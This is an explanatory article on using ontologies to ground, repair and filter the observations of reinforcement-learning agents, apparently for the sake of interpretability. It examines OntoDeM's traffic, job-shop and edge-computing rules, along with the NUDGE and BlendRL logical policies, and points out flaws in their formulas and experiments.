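# Ontologies for what reinforcement-learning agents observe and pursue, and whether they aid interpretability

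## What are ontologies and reinforcement-learning agents, and why combine them?

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program, the agent, learns by trial and error which actions earn the most reward. The agent takes in numbers and can learn from them without a description of what they mean. An ontology is a formal, machine-readable description of the concepts in a domain, their properties and relations, and the rules that hold among them. Ontologies come from symbolic artificial intelligence, in which people write knowledge down as statements and a program draws conclusions from them. Researchers who put an ontology between an agent's sensors and its learning algorithm hope that the agent will handle bad data and new situations better, and that people will find its behaviour easier to follow.

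Ghanadbashi (2024), in the University College Dublin doctoral thesis *Ontology-Enhanced Decision-Making for Autonomous Agents in Dynamic and Partially Observable Environments*, uses traffic lights at a crossroads to motivate OntoDeM, a model that adds an ontology to a standard learning agent. Suppose the controller of the lights detects only some of the vehicles, and one day an ambulance arrives, which never happened during its training.

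### A learning agent at a junction

The state is the complete condition of the junction at a given moment. Ghanadbashi describes it by the colour of the light, the time that the current phase has lasted, the queue and density of each lane as fractions of the lane's capacity, and the type, position and waiting time of the vehicles. (A vehicle counts as waiting while its speed stays below 0.1 metres per second.) The controller has two actions, Keep and Switch: it leaves the current phase running or moves to another. After each action it receives a reward, which is a single number. Here the reward is the drop in total waiting time from one step to the next:

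$$r_t = \sum_i w_i^{t} - \sum_j w_j^{t+1}$$

where $w_i^t$ is the waiting time of vehicle $i$ at step $t$. If the waiting times add up to 90 seconds at one step and 60 at the next, the agent receives +30. If the total climbs to 110 instead, it receives −20.

The agent's rule for choosing an action from what it observes is its policy, written $\pi$. Learning means searching for the policy with the highest expected return,

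$$J(\pi) = \mathbb{E}_\pi\left[\sum_{t=0}^{\infty} \gamma^t r_t\right]$$

where the discount factor $\gamma$, at least 0 and below 1, makes distant rewards count for less. The usual formal frame, as Saulières (2026), in *A Survey of Explainable Reinforcement Learning*, sets it out, is the Markov decision process: a set of states, a set of actions, a reward function, and a transition function that gives the probability of each next state after each action. Many methods also estimate a Q-value, $Q(s,a)$, which is the return the agent can expect if it takes action $a$ in state $s$ and follows its policy from then on. When there are too many states for a table, a neural network approximates the Q-values or the policy. At that point the reasons for an action become hard to read, because they lie spread across the network's numerical weights.

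A controller at a real junction never has the full state. Only some vehicles carry equipment that reports to the lights, messages arrive late or get lost, and sensors give wrong values. The agent receives only an observation, so the problem is modeled as a *partially observable* Markov decision process, which adds a set of possible observations and the probability of each one given the true state. In *An Ontology-Based Augmented Observation for Decision-Making in Partially Observable Environments*, Ghanadbashi, Zarchini and Golpayegani warn of perceptual aliasing, where two different states look the same to the agent. Suppose two cars with reporting equipment are waiting on the northern approach. There may be no cars behind them, or there may be eight without equipment. A policy that depends only on the current observation must treat both cases alike, and it will probably choose badly in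 one of them.

An agent that remembers past observations can sometimes tell such cases apart. Ghanadbashi and colleagues object that methods of this kind need long exploration and do not suit real-time decisions. This conflates slow training with slow decisions, since a network with memory may take a long time to train and still choose actions quickly afterwards. The objection is stronger for situations that the training never covered, such as the ambulance. A sensor may well report the vehicle's type as a number, but the network has not learned what to do when that number appears.

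### Goal and reward

A goal is what the agent is meant to achieve, and a reward is the signal that scores its progress. People often use the two words interchangeably. This does little harm at a quiet traffic junction, where the goal is to keep waits short for everyone and the reward measures exactly that.

When the ambulance arrives on a road with a red light, the people responsible for the junction now want a clear path for it. The reward formula above does not include this new goal. It has one term per vehicle and weights every term equally, so ten seconds of an ambulance's time count as much as ten seconds of a delivery van's. The controller can therefore earn a high reward by keeping the light green for a long queue on the other road while the ambulance stands still. This can happen without any malfunction because the reward still measures a goal that no longer applies.

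An engineer could give ambulances a larger weight before training starts. This handles ambulances with less effort than an ontology would, but it doesn't help with other events that nobody anticipated. The argument for an ontology depends on whether general knowledge about the domain can cover such events, since a list of special cases cannot.

### The same junction as an ontology

Ghanadbashi's thesis uses Feilmayr and Wöß's definition of an ontology as "a formal, explicit specification of a shared conceptualization". In the thesis's notation, an ontology has six parts: concepts, properties, relations, logical rules, weights that show how much a relation matters, and constraints that must always hold.

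Concepts form a hierarchy of classes and subclasses. In the traffic ontology, Vehicle, Cyclist and Pedestrian fall under Participant. Vehicle includes emergency vehicles, which in turn include fire engines, police cars and ambulances. A subclass inherits what holds of the class above it, so a rule about emergency vehicles also applies to fire engines. Much of the argument for using ontologies in unforeseen situations depends on this inheritance, but the rule reaches fire engines only if somebody has already classified them as emergency vehicles.

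Properties such as *hasType* or *hasPosition* attach values to things, and each relation is a triple, such as "TrafficSignalControl A, hasTrafficSignalPhase, Red". A property has a domain, the class of things it applies to, and a range, the class its values come from. The domain of *hasTrafficSignalPhase* is signal controls, and its range is the phases red, yellow and green.

Individuals are particular members of a class, such as signal control A or the ambulance now on the northern approach. The thesis is inconsistent about how it classifies Ambulance. One passage treats it as a kind of emergency vehicle, another lists it as an individual in the class Emergency, and the printed rules use it as a label that a vehicle can carry. A computer can work with any of these choices as long as the rules match, but the inconsistency will confuse a person who consults the ontology to learn how the agent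 represents an ambulance.

Three standard languages are used to write ontologies. RDF, the Resource Description Framework, represents every statement as a triple. OWL, the Web Ontology Language, defines classes, properties and the logical relations between them. SWRL, the Semantic Web Rule Language, adds if-then rules over the terms of an OWL ontology.

Such an if-then statement is an inference rule, which a program called an inference engine uses to derive new facts. Under Ghanadbashi's rule for the ambulance, if a stationary ambulance is on a road with a red light, and a stationary ordinary vehicle is on another road with a green light at the same junction, then the ambulance's road is more important and the next action is Switch.

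An inference engine can apply its rules in two directions. Forward chaining starts from known facts and derives whatever follows. For example, the facts might be that vehicle 17 is an ambulance, that it is stopped at a red light, and that an ordinary car is on the road with the green light. The class hierarchy classifies ambulances as emergency vehicles, so the engine derives that vehicle 17 is an emergency vehicle. All the conditions of the rule now hold, so the engine derives Switch.

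Backward chaining starts from a conclusion and looks for facts that would support it. In Ghanadbashi's example, the agent's goal is to update the signal timings. One rule allows the update if the agent has identified the best timings, and another requires it to identify them if it has detected congestion. The engine therefore checks whether the sensors have reported congestion. If they have, the agent identifies the best timings and then updates the signals.

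### What the combination is for

Ghanadbashi's first aim in using an ontology is to make better use of poor observations. When a stationary vehicle's waiting time is missing, one of the thesis's rules fills in how long the current light phase has lasted. This is an estimate, since the car may have just stopped, but it gives the learner a value to use.

Another aim of the thesis is for agents to adapt their goals. For example, if the ontology marks emergency vehicles as highly important, an agent can infer from the arrival of one that its current goal is no longer right. It can then adopt another goal or change its reward function. Some designs do this using a reward machine, a finite-state machine that determines which reward function applies.

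Another hope is that people will be able to understand the agent's behaviour by reading its rules. The ambulance rule shows how this could help. Taken literally, it requires a *stationary* car on the road with the green light, so it does not apply while traffic there is flowing. Ghanadbashi gives the rule as an example, and another rule may cover the case. A reader can find this gap in a minute, but nobody could find a similar one by reading the weights of a neural network. The thesis does not test this benefit. The measures for its case studies all concern performance, such as waiting times, completed trips, processed orders and time outside a desired temperature range.

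### Where the idea came from

Researchers wanted to give learning agents objects and relations before deep reinforcement learning existed. A 1998 conference paper was titled "Relational reinforcement learning", and Džeroski, De Raedt and Driessens (2001) presented the approach in a journal article, *Relational Reinforcement Learning*. In this approach, the agent reasons over objects and the relations between them instead of raw data. "An ambulance stands on a road with a red light" can be true of any ambulance at any junction, whereas a list of lane readings describes only the junction it came from. Saulières counts relational reinforcement learning among the fields that pursue performance and generalisation first, and adds that the relations an agent relies on can afterwards be used to explain what it does.

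In *Towards Deep Symbolic Reinforcement Learning*, Garnelo, Arulkumaran and Shanahan (2016) argued that deep reinforcement learning has four faults: it needs very large amounts of data, it often fails on tasks only slightly different from those it practised, it reacts without planning, and it offers no chain of reasons that a person could follow. To address these faults, they combined a neural network that turns the image into symbols with a symbolic part that learns which action to take. The network had to find the objects by itself because they distrusted hand-written symbols, whose meanings they called "parasitic on meanings in the heads of their designers". They did build in a small common-sense ontology, which assumes that objects persist over time, that things that look alike behave alike, and that nearby objects matter more than distant ones.

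They tested a prototype on a simple game in which the agent, a plus sign, gains a point for each cross it reaches and loses one for each circle. The system learned a separate table of Q-values for each pair of object types $i$ and $j$, with changes in the distance between the two objects as the state $s^{ij}$. It then added up the tables that applied at that moment and took the best action:

$$a = \arg\max_{a} \sum_{i,j} Q^{ij}(s^{ij}, a)$$

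When the objects were placed at random, crosses made up about 70 per cent of what the symbolic system collected. DQN, a standard deep reinforcement learner, stayed around 50 per cent, the level expected by chance, through 1,000 epochs of training. On a fixed grid, DQN reached 100 per cent and the symbolic system stopped at 70. Garnelo and colleagues concede that the assumption about nearby objects in their built-in ontology can leave the agent with a policy that is only locally optimal.

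They also claimed that a person can follow the system's decisions. If the plus sign moves up towards a cross, one can look in the table for that pair of objects and find a positive value for "up". This traces the actual decision, because the tables are the policy, but it goes no further than a learned number. The experiments measured only how well the agent played, not whether a person with the tables would understand the agent or predict its next move.

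### Inspecting, explaining and constraining

"Easier to interpret" can mean several things here, and evidence for one of them may be no evidence for another.

Inspecting an agent means looking at its observations, goal and rules. Suppose the controller's log reads "ambulance, northern approach, stationary". To trust that entry, one has to know that an ambulance was there and that the agent received the entry in that form. Comparing the log with camera footage would settle the first point, and reading the code would settle the second.

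Explaining an action requires more, because it means giving the reason for it. If the controller switches the lights just after the log entry appears, it may have done so for the ambulance, or because the northern queue had grown long and it would have switched anyway. The log is consistent with both explanations, so one would have to rerun the same situation without the ambulance and see whether the action changes. Saulières similarly distinguishes methods that make the decision process human-readable, so that a user understands the information and actions available to the agent, from methods that make the policy itself interpretable. Putting an ontology in front of a neural network achieves at most the first. Garnelo and colleagues used tables behind their symbols, but some of Ghanadbashi's traffic controllers use DQN, where only the network's input is expressed in named concepts.

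Constraining an agent means making certain actions unavailable to it. Ghanadbashi's traffic ontology, for example, includes the constraint that conflicting approaches never have a green light at the same time. A good average over many runs would be weak evidence that such a constraint holds, since a single violation can kill someone. Stronger evidence requires an argument or a test that covers every state the junction can reach, including those in which a sensor is wrong and the ontology misrepresents the road. A filter can block conflicting green lights without anyone understanding why the policy selected them, and an accurate explanation of that selection would not by itself prevent a collision.

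## How are sensor readings turned into concepts and relations?

The rule about a stationary ambulance can only apply once a program has detected an ambulance and determined that it is stationary. Grounding is the procedure for determining from raw data whether a concept or relation applies. OntoDeM labels readings, uses rules to infer missing ones, and relies on the data source for the rest.

### From a number to a labelled fact

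On its own, the number 42 passed on by a roadside receiver could be a speed, a queue length or a time. Ghanadbashi labels such readings with the Semantic Sensor Network ontology (SSN), a standard vocabulary for describing sensors and their data. The reading becomes a member of the class *ssn:Observation*, and an *ssn:Property* entry records what it measures. In this example, the property is waiting time, and vehicle 17 is the "feature of interest", SSN's term for the thing that has the property.

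SSN has no words for traffic. Those come from the domain ontology, whose six parts (concepts, properties, relations, rules, importance weights and constraints) Ghanadbashi writes in that order as

$$O_d = (C_d, F_d, M_d, L_d, W_d, H_d)$$

With *Vehicle* among the concepts and *hasWaitingTime* among the properties, the reading becomes the triple "vehicle 17, hasWaitingTime, 42".

At each time step $t$, the concepts and properties that agent $g$ observes make up its observation schema:

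$$O_g^t = (C_g^t, F_g^t)$$

In their work on job shops, Ghanadbashi and colleagues add two parts to the schema: relations between the observed concepts, and rules. This longer version suits OntoDeM better because the model calculates importance weights from relations and infers missing values from rules.

The learner then receives a vector, an ordered list of numbers. For the traffic controller, it holds the seven kinds of entry that make up the junction's state, from the colour of the light to the waiting times. Vehicle 17's waiting time goes in as 42, without its label. If OntoDeM has not changed any values, the network receives exactly what it would have received without an ontology. A person can read the names in the schema, but the network does not compute with them.

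Labelling also leaves out the hardest part of grounding, which is identifying what the sensor has detected. An SSN label can record that a value is a vehicle type, but not whether a white van on the northern approach is an ambulance. This problem did not arise in the traffic experiments because Ghanadbashi defined ambulances, fuel trucks, trailers and ordinary vehicles in the simulation. At a real junction, the van would have to transmit its type or a camera system would have to recognise it, and any mistake would enter the ontology as a fact.

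Even simple concepts such as waiting need a cut-off. The thesis sets the limit at 0.1 metres per second, so a car creeping through a jam at 0.2 metres per second does not count as waiting.

### Filling in missing values

OntoDeM has five methods for changing an observation before the learner receives it: augmentation, abstraction, sampling, expansion and masking. Augmentation applies the ontology's rules to the values the agent has, using forward chaining, and uses the inferred values to fill in missing values and replace faulty ones.

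Ghanadbashi and colleagues tried augmentation in a simulated job shop, a factory in which each order must pass through several operations in a fixed sequence. The agent chooses a machine for each order. Every machine has an input buffer for orders that are waiting, a processing buffer for the order it is working on, and an output buffer for finished orders. One rule infers from these whether the machine has room:

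$$n_{\text{in}} + n_{\text{out}} + n_{\text{proc}} < c \;\Rightarrow\; \text{remaining capacity is Free}$$

where the three $n$'s count the orders in each buffer and $c$ is the machine's capacity. Suppose the capacity is 6, with two orders waiting, one in process and two finished. The sum is 5, which is less than 6, so the engine derives Free. If another order arrives, the sum is 6 and the rule no longer applies.

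OWL and SWRL make an open-world assumption, under which a statement that an engine cannot derive may still be true, so failing to derive Free does not show that the machine is full. To obtain Full, an engineer would have to add a second rule for sums of at least $c$, or write a program that treats the failure to derive Free as proof of Full.

This gap matters because the printed rule cannot correct an error that occurs in the experiment. When a machine is full, the agent observes it as free 0.5 or 1 per cent of the time, depending on the noise level, but the rule applies only to machines with room. Ghanadbashi and colleagues report better scheduling with augmentation, so either their program also derives Full or the improvement has some other source.

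The three buffer counts and the capacity are already in the agent's state, so the rule adds no information, although it saves the network from learning an addition and a comparison. It could still help where the counts are more reliable than the reading they replace. That was true in the experiment because the noise affected the machines' capacity, status and working time, but not the buffer counts. In a real factory, one would have to find out which sensor is more reliable.

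Another job-shop rule estimates a machine's working time, defined as the total time it has spent processing. It adds the time spent so far on the current order to the processing times of one order in the input buffer and one in the output buffer. Suppose the machine has worked on the current order for 20 seconds, the finished order in the output buffer took 30, and the order waiting in the input buffer will need 50. The rule gives 100 seconds, but the machine has spent only 50 on these orders. The sum is closer to a measure of workload, which may well help a scheduler choose a machine, but someone who reads "working time" in the schema would misunderstand it.

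### The waiting-time rule

When a stationary vehicle's waiting time at the junction is missing, Ghanadbashi's rule sets it to $e$, the number of seconds that the current phase has lasted. The agent must already know the vehicle's lane and that it is stationary. Ghanadbashi describes the vehicles as undetectable, but in the scenario that tests partial observation, the controller lacks only the waiting times of half the vehicles. The rule would not solve the earlier example of perceptual aliasing, where a queue of two cars and a queue of ten looked the same, because the agent would have no facts about the eight undetected cars that could satisfy the rule's conditions.

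When the agent does have the required facts, the estimate can be right, too high or too low:

| Vehicle | True waiting time | Inferred waiting time |
|---|---:|---:|
| Stopped when the light turned red, 40 seconds ago | 40 s | 40 s |
| Arrived 3 seconds ago, at a light that has been red for 40 seconds | 3 s | 40 s |
| Has waited 45 seconds and not yet moved, though the light turned green 3 seconds ago | 45 s | 3 s |

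The second case is common. If there is no queue when the light turns red and cars then arrive at a steady rate, their average wait is half the time since the light changed. Using $e/2$ would then be better on average than using $e$.

The third case arises because the rule has no condition about the colour of the light. Whenever the phase changes, the inferred waiting times of cars that are still stationary drop to almost nothing. If the reward also uses the inferred times, this could distort learning as well as the observation. Suppose five cars have each waited 40 seconds at a red light when the controller switches the lights. Five seconds later, the light has been green for 3 seconds and none of the five has moved. Their true total waiting time has risen from 200 to 225 seconds, which should give a reward of −25. The inferred total instead falls from 200 to 15 seconds, giving a reward of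 +185.

An engineer could repair much of this by limiting the rule to red lights and keeping the last estimate when the light changes. The needed repair is easy to see because the rule is short and uses familiar terms. The individual facts are less helpful because "vehicle 17, hasWaitingTime, 40" looks the same whether a sensor measured the value or a rule supplied it. Anyone inspecting the schema would need another label showing the source.

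### Replacing noisy values

Abstraction replaces readings that look wrong. If a value in the current observation differs greatly from what the agent expected, the method treats it as noise. It then groups past observations under a more general concept, averages the noise-free values in the matching group, and replaces the suspect value with that average.

In Ghanadbashi's example, a queue sensor gives a noisy value at 7 a.m. on a Saturday. The agent replaces the exact time with the broader concept *morning* and averages the queues from earlier Saturday mornings. If those queues had 4, 5 and 6 cars and the sensor now reports 60, the learner receives 5 instead of 60.

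This repair makes sense if the sensor is broken, but if a lorry has broken down and there really are 60 cars, it removes the information the controller needs. Abstraction treats a surprising value as a sign of error, but unforeseen events also produce surprising values, and coping with such events is a main purpose of OntoDeM. A second sensor could help distinguish a faulty reading from a real event, but a more detailed hierarchy of times and days could not.

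The choice of group matters too. For a heating controller, Ghanadbashi groups temperatures either by part of the day, with morning lasting from 5 a.m. to noon, or by whether it is a working day. Grouping by part of the day makes sense because afternoons tend to be warmer than nights. But the temperatures come from weather data, and there is little physical reason for weekends to be warmer or colder than weekdays, so grouping by working day will usually give something close to the overall average. One of the two datasets runs from about −4 to 20 °C, so that average could be far from the temperature on a particular day. The ontology includes both categories, but someone still has to pick the one that predicts the missing value.

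### Sampling by importance

Sampling also addresses noise, but it changes how often the agent uses different readings instead of replacing them. It depends on importance weights. Ontology engineers first give each relation a weight, which may vary with the time of day. The importance weight of a concept $x$ is the average over its relations:

$$iw(x) = \frac{1}{|M(x)|}\sum_{m \in M(x)} iw(m)$$

where $M(x)$ is the set of relations that $x$ has and $|M(x)|$ is their number. Ghanadbashi applies this to an ambulance that has stopped at the junction. Being an emergency vehicle has weight 0.8, being of medium length 0.6 and being stationary 0.7, so the ambulance gets

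$$\frac{0.8 + 0.6 + 0.7}{3} = 0.7$$

Now suppose an engineer adds a relation for some minor fact, such as the side of the lane, with weight 0.2. The result becomes

$$\frac{0.8 + 0.6 + 0.7 + 0.2}{4} = 0.575$$

The ambulance is as urgent as before, but its weight has fallen because the ontology describes it more fully. Averaging can also give different vehicles the same weight. An ordinary car that the agent knows only to be stationary gets 0.7, the same as the ambulance in the original example. Taking the largest weight instead of the average would give the ambulance 0.8 both before and after the addition. One badly chosen weight could then decide the result, but adding minor facts would not lower it.

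To sample, the agent takes its readings and the importance weights, and divides a fixed sample of $u$ readings between the concepts in proportion to their weights:

$$n_x = \operatorname{round}\left(u \cdot \frac{iw(x)}{\sum_y iw(y)}\right)$$

The output is a set of readings in which important concepts appear more often. If two concepts have weights 0.7 and 0.3 and the sample size is 20, the agent takes 14 readings of the first and 6 of the second. In the traffic study, Ghanadbashi gives stationary vehicles a higher weight than moving ones, so the controller samples their waiting times more often.

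The problem with averages has only a small effect here. If the ambulance competes with one other concept of weight 0.7, it gets 9 of 20 readings instead of 10 after the engineer adds the minor fact. The problem could matter more in another part of OntoDeM, where the agent compares importance with a threshold to decide whether to reconsider its goal.

More sampling reduces random errors because they tend to cancel out across many readings. In the noisy traffic scenario, however, waiting times are inaccurate because messages arrive late or get lost, and sampling an outdated value more often does not correct it. Sampling might still help by giving more weight to stationary vehicles, but this would not remove the noise.

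### Adding inputs

Expansion uses the domain ontology to add related concepts and properties to the current schema, and searches for sensor data that can supply their values. The resulting observation has more entries. For example, a controller that receives only queue lengths might add the weather, the time of day or a congestion level calculated from traffic flow and speed.

Augmentation supplies a value for a property already in the agent's schema, whereas expansion adds a new property. An ontology can supply the concept of weather but not today's weather, so expansion adds new information only when a suitable data source exists. If the congestion level is computed from flow and speed readings that the learner already receives, it only puts those readings in a more convenient form.

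Expansion during operation is also difficult in practice because a standard neural network has a fixed number of inputs, with none for a property that turns up after training. A designer could reserve spare inputs, but the network would not have learned how to use them. None of the case studies in Ghanadbashi's thesis lists expansion among its methods, so they give no evidence about how well it works.

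### Removing inputs by similarity

Masking makes the observation smaller. In addition to the schema, it needs an action ontology, which describes each action through its relevant concepts and properties. For example, an action that changes the length of a traffic-light phase involves an intersection, a phase and a duration. The method compares every observed concept with every concept of the action. If an observed concept's similarity to each of them is below a threshold, the method removes its data from the observation the agent uses when considering that action.

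For an observed concept $x$ and an action concept $y$, let $N(x)$ and $N(y)$ be their neighbours, meaning the concepts directly related to each, and let $F(x)$ and $F(y)$ be their properties. Ghanadbashi defines similarity as

$$\mathrm{Sim}(x,y) = \sqrt{\frac{\alpha\,\mathrm{Sim}_N^2 + \beta\,\mathrm{Sim}_F^2}{2}}$$

with

$$\alpha = \frac{|N(x)|}{|N(x)| + |N(y)|}, \qquad \mathrm{Sim}_N = \sqrt{\frac{1}{2}\left(\frac{|N(x)\cap N(y)|}{|N(x)|} + \frac{|N(x)\cap N(y)|}{|N(y)|}\right)}$$

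The definitions of $\beta$ and $\mathrm{Sim}_F$ are the same, with properties in place of neighbours.

These formulas simplify a good deal. Suppose $x$ has $a$ neighbours, $y$ has $b$, and they share $k$. Then

$$\alpha\,\mathrm{Sim}_N^2 = \frac{a}{a+b}\cdot\frac{k(a+b)}{2ab} = \frac{k}{2b}$$

The number $a$ has disappeared. The same happens with the properties, which leaves

$$\mathrm{Sim}(x,y) = \frac{1}{2}\sqrt{\frac{|N(x)\cap N(y)|}{|N(y)|} + \frac{|F(x)\cap F(y)|}{|F(y)|}}$$

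The score depends on the shares of the action concept's neighbours and properties that the observed concept also has. For two identical concepts, both shares are 1 and the score is $\sqrt{2}/2$, or about 0.71, which is the maximum. An engineer who expects a scale from 0 to 1 might set a threshold of 0.8 to keep only close matches, which would mask every concept, including exact matches. Removing the outer division by 2 multiplies all scores by $\sqrt{2}$, which raises the maximum to 1 and leaves their order unchanged.

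Even with that correction, the formula gives broad observed concepts higher scores than narrow ones. Suppose an observed concept has ten neighbours and ten properties, and the action concept has two of each, all of which the observed concept shares. The pair gets the full 0.71, the same score as two identical concepts. If the roles are reversed, the score is only 0.32. A concept with many connections, such as Vehicle, is therefore harder to mask than a narrow one.

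A more basic objection is that similarity is a poor measure of relevance. An ambulance and a traffic-light phase share few properties, yet an arriving ambulance is a good reason to change the phase. An engineer could add relations between them until their similarity score rises above the threshold, but would then have decided what is relevant before calculating the score.

The method also assumes that the agent can use a different observation for each action. A network such as DQN takes one observation and computes the values of all actions from it. To follow the masking procedure exactly, such a network would have to process a separately masked input for each action.

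Ghanadbashi's masking experiments illustrate a more direct approach, in which the printed rules specify which inputs are irrelevant. The experiments concern edge computing, where phones and other devices hand tasks over to nearby servers. One rule keeps a device's location and masks its type, operating system and database whenever the device asks a server to take a task. Because this rule has the same effect every time, leaving the three inputs out of the vector from the start would achieve as much. Another rule depends on the situation, masking the user's card number only when the server is free of charge. A person who knows the domain can check either rule without working through similarity scores.

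### Building the inputs from a knowledge base

In OntoDeM, an engineer writes the state vector by hand and the ontology then changes its contents. *KB4RL* (Joualy, Demeester and Tsiogkas, 2024) proposes a design for robots in which the knowledge base determines the vector itself and the list of available actions. The knowledge base consists of RDF triples about tasks, robots, objects and physics, which the program queries in SPARQL, the standard query language for RDF.

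The design uses two kinds of triple, one for what a task requires and one for what meets each requirement on a particular robot. A task such as picking something up requires a tool, an object and a place. With simplified names, the triples for the tool might be "pick_up, requires, tool" and "forklift, tool, forks". The word *tool* is the last part of the first triple and the relation in the second, so a query can follow the link from the task to the forks. A robotic arm can use the same task description, with a gripper in place of the forks.

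The first query finds everything the task requires, looks up what fills each requirement for this robot, and collects the possible states of those things. A pallet's states might include whether its fork holes are free or hidden. A second query turns these named states into an array of numbers for the learner, and a third turns the numbers back into names. The third query also helps people interpret the array, because it gives every discrete entry a definite meaning.

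A fourth query collects the actions. As printed, it has a variable where the relation *has_action* should be, so it returns anything two links away from the robot. The agent's actions could then include the state of a pallet. The error is easy to correct, but a small mistake in a query can change what the agent is able to do.

Joualy and colleagues also use the named states to help a robot handle situations that its first training did not cover. Suppose a forklift has learned to pick up pallets but has no action for moving obstacles, and rigid boxes hide the holes on both sides of a pallet. The program searches the states from which the robot can succeed for those with the smallest Hamming distance from the current state, meaning the fewest entries that differ. It finds two possible changes. The holes could go from hidden to free, or the box could go from rigid to deformable. The program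 rejects the second as physically impossible. The robot then practises with low-level motor commands until it has learned to clear the holes, and a final round of training adds this new action to the old ones. Afterwards the robot may move a box that blocks one side if this is quicker than driving round to the other.

When situations are represented by named states, a difference in a single entry can describe a useful subgoal, whereas a count of differing pixels between camera images would be little help in working out how to get from one situation to another. Counting differing entries still treats all changes as equally difficult, and somebody has to specify that rigid boxes do not turn soft.

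Gaps in the knowledge base also do more harm in this design. If nobody has recorded that pallets have a weight, the query will leave weight out of the state, even if the forklift has a sensor for it. An OntoDeM agent could still receive the raw reading if an engineer had included it in the vector. Joualy and colleagues expect that writing all the necessary knowledge by hand will be infeasible for real-world applications, and they hope to gather it from other sources. They describe no perception system that would decide whether a hole is hidden or a box is rigid. So far, they have evaluated the framework only by having people judge the policies it produced.

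## Who supplies the concepts, and can an agent learn them?

In OntoDeM, people supply the concepts. Ghanadbashi follows five stages of ontology development: requirements, design, development, integration and evaluation. For the junction, the requirements would be questions the ontology has to answer, such as whether an emergency vehicle is waiting at a red light. Design would identify the classes and relations needed to answer them, and development would write those classes and relations as OWL statements and rules. Integration would connect the ontology to existing vocabularies, such as SSN for sensor data or the Human Time Ontology, which the thesis uses for times and dates. Evaluation would check that the ontology is consistent and answers the original questions.

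Much of this work has to be redone for each domain. The thesis has separate ontologies for traffic, edge computing and job shops, and it gives example inference rules for sixteen purposes (four in traffic, nine in edge computing and three in the job shop). A rule about machine buffers, for example, doesn't apply to a road junction. Experts also have to choose the importance weights, which they can't look up anywhere.

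When the domain changes, inheritance makes some updates easy: an engineer can add a new model of fire engine just by stating its class. Other small edits have larger effects. Suppose the city decides that a vehicle counts as waiting below 0.5 metres per second instead of 0.1. An engineer can change the number in a minute, but the network learned from observations and rewards that used the old limit. Since "waiting time" would now measure something different under the same name, the engineer would have to test the policy again and perhaps retrain it.

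### Turning "close by" into a function

Delfosse, Dhami and colleagues (2023), in *Interpretable and Explainable Logical Policies via Neurally Guided Symbolic Abstraction*, presented NUDGE, an agent whose policy consists of weighted logical rules. Its input is a list of the objects on a game screen with their types and positions. Each predicate, meaning a named property or relation such as "close by", has a function that turns this input into a number between 0 and 1. For "close by", a suitable function of the distance $d$ between two objects is

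$$v(d) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-(\alpha-d)/\tau}}$$

where $\alpha$ is the distance at which the value is 0.5 and $\tau$ sets how gradually it changes. With $\alpha = 20$ pixels and $\tau = 5$, an enemy 10 pixels away gets 0.88 and one 40 pixels away gets 0.02.

A sharp cut-off would give only 0 or 1. The gradual function is differentiable, so a training algorithm can calculate how a small change in $\alpha$ would affect the agent's choices and adjust $\alpha$ accordingly. NUDGE learns the weights of its rules, but it doesn't adjust its predicates this way. People write the predicates' functions in advance.

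In GetOut, the agent has to fetch a key and reach a door while avoiding an enemy. One learned rule favors jumping if an enemy is close by. The program multiplies the values of the rule's conditions, which gives a score of 0.88 at a distance of 10 pixels if the agent and enemy are identified with certainty. The rule's weight then scales this score. If several rules support the same action, the program takes a smooth approximation of the largest result. Finally, a softmax function turns the results into a probability for each action, with the probabilities adding up to 1.

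NUDGE finds its rules using a neural network that has already learned the game. It starts with short rules, adds one condition at a time, and keeps the candidates whose choices best match the network's. But it can build rules only from predicates that people wrote: six for GetOut, nine for 3Fishes (eat the smaller fish, avoid the bigger one) and eight for Loot (open chests with keys of the same colour). Delfosse and colleagues acknowledge that NUDGE can approximate a neural policy only if these predicates are expressive enough.

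With a suitable list, a person can adapt the NUDGE agent quickly. In one variant of 3Fishes, colour decides which fish the agent may eat. The researchers replaced "is bigger" with "same colour" in the rules, and NUDGE earned an average return of 3.26 without retraining, against −0.37 for a neural agent. This shows how easy the rules are to edit, but it is a poor test of adaptation because nobody told the neural agent what had changed. A larger GetOut world with five enemies is a better test because the researchers edited neither agent. NUDGE scored 3.60 in that world, and the neural agent scored −20.88.

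However, the rules alone don't determine the behaviour. When Delfosse and colleagues kept the rules for Loot but set every weight to 1, the return fell from 5.66 to 0.51, about the same as random play.

### Adding a neural policy and a language model

A rule agent struggles with anything its predicates don't express, such as the exact moment to dodge a coconut. Shindo, Delfosse and colleagues (2024), in *BlendRL*, therefore combined the rules with a neural network that sees the pixels:

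$$\pi(a \mid s) = \beta\,\pi_{\text{neural}}(a \mid s) + (1-\beta)\,\pi_{\text{logic}}(a \mid s)$$

The blending weight $\beta$, between 0 and 1, comes from a second set of rules. In the Atari game Kangaroo, the player climbs ladders to reach a young kangaroo while monkeys throw coconuts. $\beta$ rises when a monkey or coconut is nearby and falls when nothing is. If $\beta$ is 0.8, the network gives "up" a probability of 0.1 and the rules give it 0.9, the agent goes up with probability $0.8 \times 0.1 + 0.2 \times 0.9 = 0.26$.

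The combination scored higher than either part alone. PPO, in the table below, is a standard algorithm for training neural policies. In Seaquest, a submarine rescues divers, shoots sharks and has to surface for oxygen. In Donkey Kong, the player climbs past rolling barrels.

| Game | Rules only (NUDGE) | Network only (PPO) | BlendRL | Human |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Kangaroo | 3,058 | 790 | 12,619 | 2,739 |
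| Seaquest | 64 | 837 | 4,204 | 4,425 |
| Donkey Kong | 122 | 2,080 | 3,541 | 7,320 |

NUDGE had the same action rules as BlendRL in this comparison, so worse rules can't explain its low scores in Seaquest and Donkey Kong. BlendRL's play in these games depends heavily on its network, which people can't read. The blending weights also matter to a reader because they affect how much the agent uses its action rules. One Seaquest rule sends the submarine up when oxygen is low, but the rule that would give the logic policy control when oxygen is low ended training with a weight of only 0.02.

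BlendRL uses GPT-4o, a large language model from OpenAI, to write the predicates, the rules and the Python functions that calculate the predicates' values. Shindo and colleagues argue that this removes the need for an expert to supply them. Their prompts suggest that someone still has to know how to play the game, Kangaroo, but not how to write a logic program. For example, one prompt tells the model in English that the player should go right if it is to the left of a ladder on the same level, and the model translates this into logic.

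The printed functions also contain mistakes. Leaving aside a factor for whether the object is visible, "close by" is

$$v(d) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-d}}$$

which is 0.5 when the objects touch and approaches 1 as they move apart. This is the wrong way round. Another function, which should detect whether the submarine has collected all six divers, applies the same S-shaped curve to $1/(6-n)$, where $n$ is the number collected. With no divers on board, "full" gets 0.54 and "not full" gets 0.46.

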